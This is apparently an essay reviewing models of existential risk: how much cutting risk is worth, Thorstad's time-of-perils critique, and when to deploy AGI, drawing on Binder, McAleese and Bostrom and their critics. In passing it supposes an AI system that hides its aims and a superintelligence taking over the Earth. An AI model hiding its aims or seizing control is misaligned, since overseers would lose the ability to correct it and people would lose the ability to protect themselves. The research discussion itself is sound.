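The history of climate change mostly supports the advice. Warming was slow enough for scientists to measure it and for governments to respond, and emissions are now well below the worst scenario. But greenhouse gases built up for decades before that response, and later generations cannot easily remove them. A danger that accumulates slowly gives people time to act, but the damage becomes harder to undo the longer they wait.

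Covid-19 casts doubt on the idea that warnings lead to action. Specialists had expected a burst of spending on defence against future pandemics, followed by neglect. Ord observes that the burst never came, and that spending was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. If a pandemic that killed millions led to so little preparation, a risk that gives warnings may need almost as much early work as one that gives none.

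Smaller AI disasters that could serve as warnings look likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In their view, AI risk is less sharp than it seems, but people might learn little from a power grid accident about an AI system that hides its aims.

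Gradual disempowerment is the most serious exception to Ord's advice. Because it is neither sudden nor sharp, people following the advice would give it low priority and leave it to later generations, who will see it more clearly. But it erodes their ability to respond, since voters and workers whom the economy no longer needs are less able to force a change. Ord assumes that people will still be able to act once they notice the danger. That is plausible for most slow risks, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it fails for this one, and early work on it deserves higher priority than its slow pace suggests.

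## Why it matters whether a reduction in risk lasts

Ord's advice to favour risks that are soon, sudden and sharp leaves out how long the benefit of reducing a risk lasts. Some work, such as a treaty that expires, protects people for a few years, while other work lowers the hazard permanently. How much that difference matters depends on whether the danger comes from a state or from a transition.

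### A future with constant risk

The standard model goes back to Ord and to Adamczewski (2017), in *The expected value of the long-term future*. The philosopher David Thorstad extended it in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in *High risk, low reward* (2023). It assumes that every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same chance r of existential catastrophe. It also assumes that the catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value follows it. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so this century contributes v(1 − r), the next one v(1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, meaning the average over all the ways things could go, is the sum of that series:

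V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like ours. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century, worth v, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

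f × r × v/r = f × v

and r has dropped out. Halving this century's risk adds half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk gives people more to remove, but it shortens the future that survivors can expect by the same factor. With r at 20%, the halving raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v. Even removing the risk completely for N centuries would add only N × v.

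Halving the risk in every century, by contrast, lowers r to 10% and raises the value of the future to 9v. The gain is 5v, ten times the gain from halving the risk in a single century. In general, a lasting cut by a fraction f adds f/(1 − f) × v/r. For small cuts, this is about 1/r times the gain from a one-off cut of the same size, so the lower a state risk is, the more it matters that a reduction lasts. A lasting cut adds about five times as much as a one-off cut at a risk of 20%, and about a thousand times as much at 0.1%.

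### A single step followed by safety

Now suppose the 20% risk comes from a transition that happens this century, and that the risk afterwards is 0.1% a century. If humanity survives the transition, its future is worth v/0.001, or 1,000v. With an 80% chance of survival, the expected value is 800v. Halving the transition risk raises this to 900v. The gain of 100v is 200 times the gain in the constant-risk case, although the reduction is the same size and lasts just as long.

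| | No action | Halve this century's risk | Halve the risk in every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4v | 4.5v | 9v |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 800v | 900v | 1,800v |

The one-off cut in risk is worth so much in the second row because the danger does not come back. With a state risk, people who survive this century face the same danger in the next.

State risk still matters after a successful transition. If people left the transition risk at 20% but permanently halved the later 0.1% state risk, the value of the future would rise to 1,600v, a much larger gain than the 100v from halving the transition risk. The full gain depends on the reduction being permanent.

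### Why a high risk can weaken the case for reducing it

Many people who think reducing existential risk is astronomically important also think the risk is very high, and they treat that as a reason to work on reducing it. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that it is closer to a reason against. In the constant-risk model, a higher r never makes a proportional cut in risk more valuable, and it makes a cut of a fixed number of percentage points less valuable. For example, cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when r is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when r is 20%.

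Even under more optimistic assumptions, reducing risk is worth much less when the risk is high. Later centuries might be worth more than ours, because more people could live in them and live better. Let v be the value of this century. If the value of later centuries grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%. Even a lasting cut can be worth little: if every century is worth v, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of v.

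Thorstad finds that the case does hold under the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. The single transition above is a time of perils that lasts one century. If the period lasts longer, a cut made now is worth less, because people who survive this century still have to survive the other dangerous ones. With 20% risk per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20v if the perils last for one century, 16v for two, 2.8v for ten and 0.1v for fifty. The later risk also has to be very low. If it is 1% instead of 0.1%, the figure for two centuries drops from 16v to 1.6v.

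Thorstad compares this to decisions within a single life. A person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving Saturday. A person who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive Saturday, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad allows that some work to reduce existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the further claim that such work is far more valuable than everything else.

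### Cumulative risk and background risk

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that similar problems affect some well-known calculations. In one of them, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He reasoned that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

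Bostrom's figure is correct if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20% that many worried people accept. People today can more plausibly change the risk in this century and perhaps the next few. If the risk stays at 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves about 50 lives in expectation, because survivors can expect only five more centuries of a billion lives each. If surviving this century instead gave humanity a 1% chance of the full billion years, the same cut would save about a million lives. The less likely humanity is to last after this century, the more Bostrom's figure overstates the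 benefit.

Thorstad's other complaint is about background risk, meaning all the dangers that a given project does not address. His example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the cost per year of human life saved if the world spent $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by 1%. They assumed humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad recalculated their results with a total existential risk of 20% a century.

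| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk, lasting cut | With 20% total risk, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

For comparison, he puts the best global health charities at about $100 per life-year. Most of the revised figures are far worse than that.

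These results depend heavily on the assumption that the total risk is 20% a century. If it is 1%, a lasting cut costs almost the same as in the original study, and a cut that lasts only for this century costs a hundred times more than a lasting one, compared with five times more at 20%. So a biosecurity programme looks best if its effects last and if people also deal with the other large dangers. Work on different risks is therefore complementary, because making the AI transition safer raises the value of every lasting reduction in pandemic risk.

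### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad's 2022 draft calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The published version is milder and finds the arguments for it inconclusive.

One of those arguments is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought our power had outgrown our wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how these virtues would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so each would already bear that share of the loss from a catastrophe. A united world would have less than seven times the stake of either country, and he thinks risk has to fall by a far larger factor than that. Voters would also probably reject a government much more patient than they are. But the size of an actor's stake is an imperfect guide to what it can achieve,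 because a united world could end an arms race that no country can end alone, however large its stake.

He is also not persuaded by the economic argument that wealthier societies will buy enough safety, and he doesn't expect settling other planets to help much. Settling them would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate, and a few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars would be better protected, since even light takes years to travel between them, but they are probably many millennia in the future.

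Thorstad's largest omission, which he acknowledges in a footnote, is the argument that AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by giving a single authority the means to control all the other risks. This version of the hypothesis matters most here because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total and is the clearest candidate for a transition. The forecasts are only partly encouraging, since the experts surveyed in 2026 expected much of the danger from AI to persist after 2050.

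### How much chance of safety is enough?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who discussed Thorstad's argument on the EA Forum, accepts that a very large future requires a very low risk. If no arrangement of society, at any level of technology, brings the risk that low, the future will not be very large whatever we do. If some arrangement does, people will probably put serious effort into finding it, though they may not get there before a catastrophe. The question is therefore whether humanity has any real chance of reaching such a condition, which is a much easier test to pass than being likely to reach it.

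The model shows what that chance is worth. Let p be the probability that surviving this century leads to a lasting low risk s per century, and suppose that otherwise the risk stays at r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then adds

f × v × (p × r/s + 1 − p)

With r at 20%, s at 0.1% and a 10% chance of reaching safety, halving this century's risk is worth about 10v, twenty times the constant-risk figure. If the chance of reaching safety is 1%, halving the risk is worth only 1.5v. But if s is also lowered to one in a million per century, that value rises to about 1,000v. The result depends mainly on the ratio p/s, so the dispute is about whether the probability of reaching a safer future falls as fast as its value rises.

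Several of Thorstad's critics think the risks will not stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay that draws on Cotton-Barratt's point about transitions, puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, an estimate it describes as subjective. It starts from the Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, which allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The essay argues that this is too pessimistic, partly because a superintelligent AI may be impossible or may kill nobody, and in either case the danger does not repeat each year.

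Uncertainty about the rate also strengthens the case for lasting reductions. If rates of 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate. This uncertainty doesn't change the value of a proportional cut in this century's risk alone, which is f × v at every constant rate and therefore also on average. One-off work is worth more than this only if the risk later falls.

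In late 2025, Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* pointed out that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so showing that the time of perils is unproven, or even improbable, does not show that the stakes are low. That December, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposed in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that near-zero risk has a 10% chance of being possible, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving until it gets there. Together, these probabilities divide the expected value of reducing risk by about a hundred, which is little compared with estimates of up to 10⁵² future lives. One commenter replied that the case for reducing risk now assumes that dangerous technology, if used well, can remove nearly all other risk, and that many people do not believe this.

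In a reply later the same month, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad argued that the critics pick probabilities without arguing for them. The version of the hypothesis that yields enormous values requires risk to be high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. He sees no reason to give that combination a probability of 1%. One can invent any number of strange futures, such as one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them must have minute probabilities because they exclude one another. He adds that a defender who says "even a small chance is enough" about the time of perils, then about population growth, and then about the right moral theory has to multiply those small chances together.

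In a comment on that post, Chappell objected that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that the published paper had called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive but had not called its probability negligible. He is right about that. Thorstad is also right that the probability needs an argument, but the carols are a poor comparison. People who worry about existential risk already accept that the present risk is high, so they need to defend the claim that it will later fall and stay low. Humanity's survival record shows that the natural risk is at most a small fraction of 1% per century, so a very low risk is possible in principle, but nobody knows whether a technologically advanced society can return to that level. A probability of 1% or more seems reasonable for a large fall in risk, but it is much harder to justify for a fall that lasts a million years.

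### How long reductions last

Treating every reduction as lasting either one century or forever leaves out most real policies. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in years and let both the risk and the duration of a reduction vary. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year afterwards. A programme that halves the risk for just five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year forever, the same programme would be worth about 2.5 such years.

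The table below gives his results, in days of a world like today's, for a much smaller reduction of one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. The row for two dangerous periods describes a future in which high risk returns after a long safe interval.

| The reduction lasts | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.2 days | 1.7 | 11 | 16 |
| One dangerous period, then safety | 3.2 | 32 | 76 | 114 |
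| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 | 26 | 62 | 139 |

Making a short-lived reduction in risk last ten times longer makes it nearly ten times as valuable, but the gain is much smaller if the reduction already lasts a long time. Under constant risk, the gain shrinks because humanity will probably not survive long enough to benefit from the extra protection, and with one dangerous period, it shrinks because most of the danger has passed. The future with two dangerous periods overtakes the others only in the last column, presumably because a reduction that lasts 2,000 years is still in effect when the danger returns. People who expect several transitions therefore have more reason to build protections that last beyond the first one.

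His safe periods still carry a risk of 0.01% a year, though. At that rate, the chance of lasting another million years is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so the very long futures that critics of Thorstad care about are almost absent from these figures.

Muñoz Morán doubts that reductions in risk often last more than fifty years. A law that restricts computing power for AI might be repealed after the next election, whereas a shield in space against asteroids could work for thousands of years. Each generation also has to maintain what earlier ones achieved. Thorstad calculates that if our generation runs a one in ten risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

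Other people's efforts also shorten the time for which a reduction makes a difference. If someone else would have taken the same measure in five years, taking it now gains only those five years of protection. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* goes further and argues that the benefit of work on near-term extinction soon fades to nothing. That is hard to accept for extinction itself. If the work prevents extinction, everything that people do afterwards depends on it, and the benefit shrinks only as later dangers threaten the survivors.

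For a state risk, however, the discount can be very large. In the earlier example of a 20% step followed by 0.1% a century, permanently removing a tenth of the later risk, about what Ord attributes to supervolcanoes, would add roughly 89v. If people a century later would have removed it anyway, removing it now adds less than 0.1v. Nobody can make a transition safer after it has happened, so later generations cannot do the work that people leave undone before the step.

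## How long to wait before a dangerous step

People preparing for a dangerous step must decide when to stop preparing and take it. The decision is hardest when the step would also end a state risk, as a successful superintelligent AI might. A geoengineering project poses the same problem if it could end much of the danger from climate change but might go badly wrong.

### When waiting stops paying

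Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, works out the best moment to act. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls the model "minimalist", and it needs only two ingredients. One is the background hazard rate, η (eta). The other is p(t), the chance of catastrophe if people take the step at time t. A successful step ends all further risk, and the only goal is to reach that safe condition. With a constant η, the chance of getting there is the chance of surviving until t times the chance that the step then goes well:

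W(t) = e^(−ηt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate η. It raises the second at the rate −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)), where −p′(t) is the speed at which the step risk is falling. Waiting pays for as long as the second rate is larger. If safety research reduces the step risk by a constant proportion λ (lambda) each year, then −p′ = λp, and the two rates balance when λp = η(1 − p). Solving for p gives the risk at which to act:

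p* = η/(η + λ)

Starting from a risk p₀ above that threshold, the wait is (1/λ) × ln(p₀/p*).

Suppose the step risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The threshold is then 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the step risk takes 30 years to fall that far. If the background hazard is 1% a year, the threshold rises to about 9% and the wait shortens to 8 years. The table gives other cases, all starting from 20%.

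| Background hazard a year | Fall in step risk a year | Act when step risk reaches | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | none | 80% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.0% | 5 years | 94% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so the first and fifth rows share a threshold of 9.1% even though one wait is ten times as long as the other. Faster safety progress always lowers the risk worth accepting, but the wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress finishes the work soon and very slow progress achieves too little to justify the exposure.

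Missing the best date by a few years matters little when the background hazard is low. In the 30-year case, acting after 20 years gives a 95.4% chance of success and acting after 40 years gives 95.7%, compared with 96.1% at the optimum. Acting at once gives 80%. With a background hazard of 1%, however, a 30-year wait would reduce the chance of success to 73%, which is worse than acting at once.

Waiting is also worthwhile only for a limited time. Even if research eventually made the step perfectly safe, a party facing a 20% step risk should not wait so long that the accumulated background risk exceeds 20%. It reaches that level after 223 years at 0.1% a year and after 22 years at 1%. Binder concludes more generally that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually take the step however dangerous it is, because never taking it makes extinction certain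 eventually. This conclusion fails if people can keep lowering the background hazard by other means. As η approaches zero, the step risk worth accepting also approaches zero.

### Actors who fear for their own survival

Few governments or companies try to maximise humanity's chance of survival. They care more about their own survival, or that of their citizens and ideals, and they can perish in many disasters that humanity would outlive. Their η is therefore higher than humanity's. Binder suggests that a government threatened by nuclear war might put its η at nearly 1% a year even in fairly peaceful times. If step risk falls by 10% a year, that government would take the step once the risk had fallen to about 9%, although the right threshold for humanity, with an η of 0.1% a year, is about 1%.

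For this reason, Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could raise existential risk. The technique might reduce the step risk enough for a frightened government to accept it, but still leave it higher than humanity should accept.

Sharing a technique that reduces risk can backfire, but only if it changes who goes first. If the frightened government is the only party that could take the step, it will eventually act at a 9% risk anyway, so a technique that lets it act at 8% today makes everyone safer. Suppose instead that a careful laboratory has a system with a 2% risk and plans to wait seven years until the risk is 1%. A rival government's system carries a 20% risk, so the government would wait eight years, by which time the laboratory would already have launched. If the laboratory publishes a technique that halves the government's risk, the government will be ready in about a year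 and will act at 9%. The laboratory would have done better to share the technique after its own launch, or to give the government less to fear in the meantime.

Rivalry can shorten the wait even more than fear does. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that great uncertainty normally makes it valuable to delay an irreversible decision, yet the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. Tan models their behaviour as a preemption game, in which each side wants to move before the other. Binder's formula assumes a single decision-maker, so a race will usually produce shorter waits than the formula gives.

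### One year of delay against one year of exposure

McAleese asks whether delaying superintelligence by one year would raise or lower total existential risk, rather than looking for the best date to build it. He guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022, when he was writing, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guesses that research would need about 50 years to solve the problem, so each year of work would reduce that risk by about one percentage point.

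He compares this with the state risks people would face during another year of waiting. Ord's figures for natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage total roughly 0.003% a year, so a year of research removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of exposure adds. If these were the only other dangers, he estimates, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

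But other dangerous technologies may arrive in the meantime. McAleese counts engineered pandemics among the step risks. Added to Ord's figures for unforeseen and other human-made dangers, their risk comes to about 8% a century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that delays of centuries would probably be unwise, and that accelerating AI might reduce total risk if these other dangers are larger than AI risk or growing. If superintelligence were built first, people would face one dangerous step instead of several, but they would have less time to make that step safe.

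The case for delay still holds on McAleese's numbers despite this complication. An 8% risk from the other dangers, spread evenly over the century, is a little under 0.1% a year, which is less than a tenth of the one-point reduction he expects from a year of safety research. Haste would be justified only if the other dangers were concentrated in the next few decades, or if safety research were at least ten times less productive than he guesses. Neither is absurd, since he calls the one-point figure very uncertain and hopes only that it is right to within a factor of ten.

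McAleese also assumes that the risk falls in a straight line, so each year of research is equally useful until the problem is solved. If the risk instead fell by 2% of its current level each year, the first year would still remove one percentage point, but each later year would remove less. With a background hazard of 0.09% a year, Binder's rule would give a wait of about 120 years, ending when the step risk reached 4%. The wait is longer than 50 years because the problem is harder under this assumption than McAleese supposes, even though people would act before fully solving it.

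### Counting only the people alive today

In his working paper, Bostrom arrives at much shorter waits. Most of his earlier work on existential risk took what he calls an impersonal perspective, which gives weight to all the future generations who might exist. Here he takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He argues that the world without superintelligence is far from safe for them, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

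His simplest calculation sets launching at once against never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

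(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever x is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The 97% does not mean that launching at such a risk is the best choice, because people could also launch later. To find the best date, Bostrom lets the catastrophe risk fall at a rate r. People die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch and at a rate m₁ of about 0.07% after a successful one. The best launch time is

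t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

This is Binder's rule, but it uses an ordinary person's chance of dying instead of humanity's chance of dying out. The threshold is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which would equal Binder's η/(η + λ) if m₁ were zero. Throughout the table, the starting risk is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, and only the background hazard differs.

| What the decision-maker wants to protect | Background hazard a year | Act at a step risk of | Wait |
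|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, facing only McAleese's state risks | 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years |
| Humanity, in Binder's example | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| A government that fears nuclear war | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| The life expectancy of people alive today | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |

Most of the disagreement between Binder's and Bostrom's results therefore comes from what they count as a loss. Bostrom considers the people alive now, so their deaths from old age are the main harm of delay, while Binder considers humanity as a whole and does not count those deaths as a loss.

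By contrast, the 1,400-year figure, which some readers called arbitrary, hardly affects the timing. Even if people could live forever after a successful launch, the threshold in the last row would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The gain from a successful launch is already so large that the timing depends mainly on people's chance of living to benefit from it.

Bostrom's results for other starting risks are below. One entry corrects a misprint that a reader found. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, but the published table has 14.3.

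| Safety progress a year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the top row, where research cannot lower the risk at all, launching immediately raises existing people's life expectancy even at a 95% chance of extinction. Long waits appear only where the risk is high and progress is moderate or slow.

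Bostrom then changes the values one at a time. Some people care less about benefits that are further off, which a discount rate of 3% a year reflects. Discounting favours longer waits, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future while death at the launch would come soon. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the waits shorten again. People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, which makes them more cautious about risking the years they already expect. With safety progress of 10% a year, the waits are as follows.

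| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life afterwards twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Under the last set of assumptions, people would launch at a risk of 18% to 21%. None of these changes brings the acceptable risk close to Binder's 1%. These changes matter far more when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, people would launch at once without discounting but wait 612 years with it.

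In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, Charles Jones asked how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The answer depends strongly on how fast the value of extra wealth declines, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. When Jones assumed that the AI would also reduce death rates, as a cure for ageing would, the total risk worth accepting became much larger.

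### Pausing just before the end

Safety progress has been steady so far, but Bostrom thinks it will come unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once developers have a deployable system, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The first sixteen months cut the risk by almost half. At the 5% rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

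If AGI were available today, the best pause on the slower of those schedules would be about four months for a starting risk of 5%, sixteen months for 20% or 50%, and a little over six years for 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the lengths follow directly from Bostrom's guesses about when research will slow down.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can speed up the arrival of AGI. In one example, AGI would normally arrive in five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then. For starting risks of 20% and 50%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for sixteen months. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would lose five years of slow safety progress but reach the fast progress sooner, and fewer of them would die before the launch.

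The plan works only if the pause happens. A leading developer can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom notes that any current lead is a few months. A sixteen-month pause would therefore require rivals to agree to it or governments to enforce it, and hurrying towards AGI could make both harder to get. He lists many ways such a pause might go wrong. For example, it could come too early and discredit later pauses, or it could become a permanent ban.

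His model of testing improves on a pause of fixed length. The decision-maker does not know whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and considers all seven equally likely. A test takes place each time research lowers the risk by a further fifth, and the chance of failing it equals the current risk. Such tests expose a very dangerous system quickly, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, since a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten.

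Tests can shorten or lengthen the wait. In the scenario where AGI is available now and later progress is slow, they raise the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When later progress is faster, they cut the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk. The decision-maker is 3 to 4% better off in both cases because safe systems launch sooner and dangerous ones later. Bostrom recommends settling in advance how the launch will depend on the test results, and adds that the tests are useless unless the people in charge are willing to act on them.

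### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations. He accepts that Bostrom states this limitation openly, but thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions while readers still absorb them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a website popular with AI safety researchers, added in the site's discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on slim chances of immortality.

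Bostrom replied there that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He sees it as one of several ethical theories that should each be given some weight in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which he says is even further from how governments decide. He had meant to include an impersonal analysis in this paper too, but left it for later work that he might never do.

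One reader measured how much a small concern for the future would change the results. In the case with a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the best wait for existing people is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Giving up half would allow a wait of at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table. Even the 11-year wait is no small sacrifice, since at present death rates about a quarter of the people now alive would die during it. Still, the short waits are best only for people who are almost completely indifferent to future generations, and few people are.

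Häggström also doubts that existing people want what the calculation assumes they want. He thinks most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took the step, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar point, that in the surgery comparison a planner has taken the decision away from the patient. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the options can inform a patient's choice without replacing it. He agreed that people care about their children, which favours waiting, but pointed out that they also care about their ageing parents. The point about parents is a fair reply about timing, but it does not address the demand for consent.

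Other critics argued that superintelligence is not the only alternative to stagnation. Medicine might slow ageing without it, and narrower AI or improvements in human intelligence might give people much of what they want. Bostrom does consider a fall in death rates before the launch. If they dropped immediately to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk would grow from sixteen months to about six years, or to fifteen with a lower discount rate. One commenter objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so it does not affect his main results. In reply to another, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said that progress had been slow so far. The critics' objection is strong because his short waits depend on the 2.5% death rate, and superintelligence is only one possible way to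 lower it.

All these models also take safety progress as given. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to let people pause deployment and work on safety. Houlden corrected the results in 2025 because the original code had missed the best pauses in some cases. More basically, nobody has measured how fast the risk falls, or knows that it will fall at all. Delay could even make the step more dangerous, for example because, as McAleese describes, more groups can afford to build a superintelligence as computing gets cheaper, including some with no safety team.

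Binder's formula shows how a mistake about progress would affect the chance of success. Suppose people expect a 20% step risk to fall by 10% a year, but it falls by only 1% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, they would wait 30 years and then take the step at a risk of 15%. Their chance of success would be 83%, slightly better than the 80% they would have had by taking the step immediately. With a background hazard of 1% a year, they would wait only 8 years, but their chance of success would drop to 75%.

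## Does faster technological progress raise or lower the total risk?

The timing models deal with when to take one dangerous step, and treat the rest of technology as background. But governments, companies and universities also affect how fast technology as a whole advances. In the 2024 version of their paper, the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argue that concern for humanity's long-term survival should typically favour faster progress, though people who fear for humanity's future often assume that slower is safer. They also work out when their conclusion fails.

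### Danger that depends only on the level reached

Suppose first that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level has its own mix of dangers and protections, such as widespread tools for engineering pathogens alongside the ability to make vaccines quickly. If technology keeps rising, it passes through every level exactly once, so we can add up cumulative risk, X, level by level instead of year by year:

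X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

The first integral runs over all future time, and the second over all levels of technology from today's upwards. Each unit of progress takes time 1/Ȧ, so going faster through any range of levels reduces the risk from that range, however dangerous it is, without changing the risk from any other range.

If X, the hazard added up over all future time, is finite, a burst of progress lowers it. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary burst only changes when it happens. A permanent acceleration, however, can make an infinite X finite. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology rises by the same amount every century, the risks add up roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If it rises with the square of time, they add up roughly like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays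 finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

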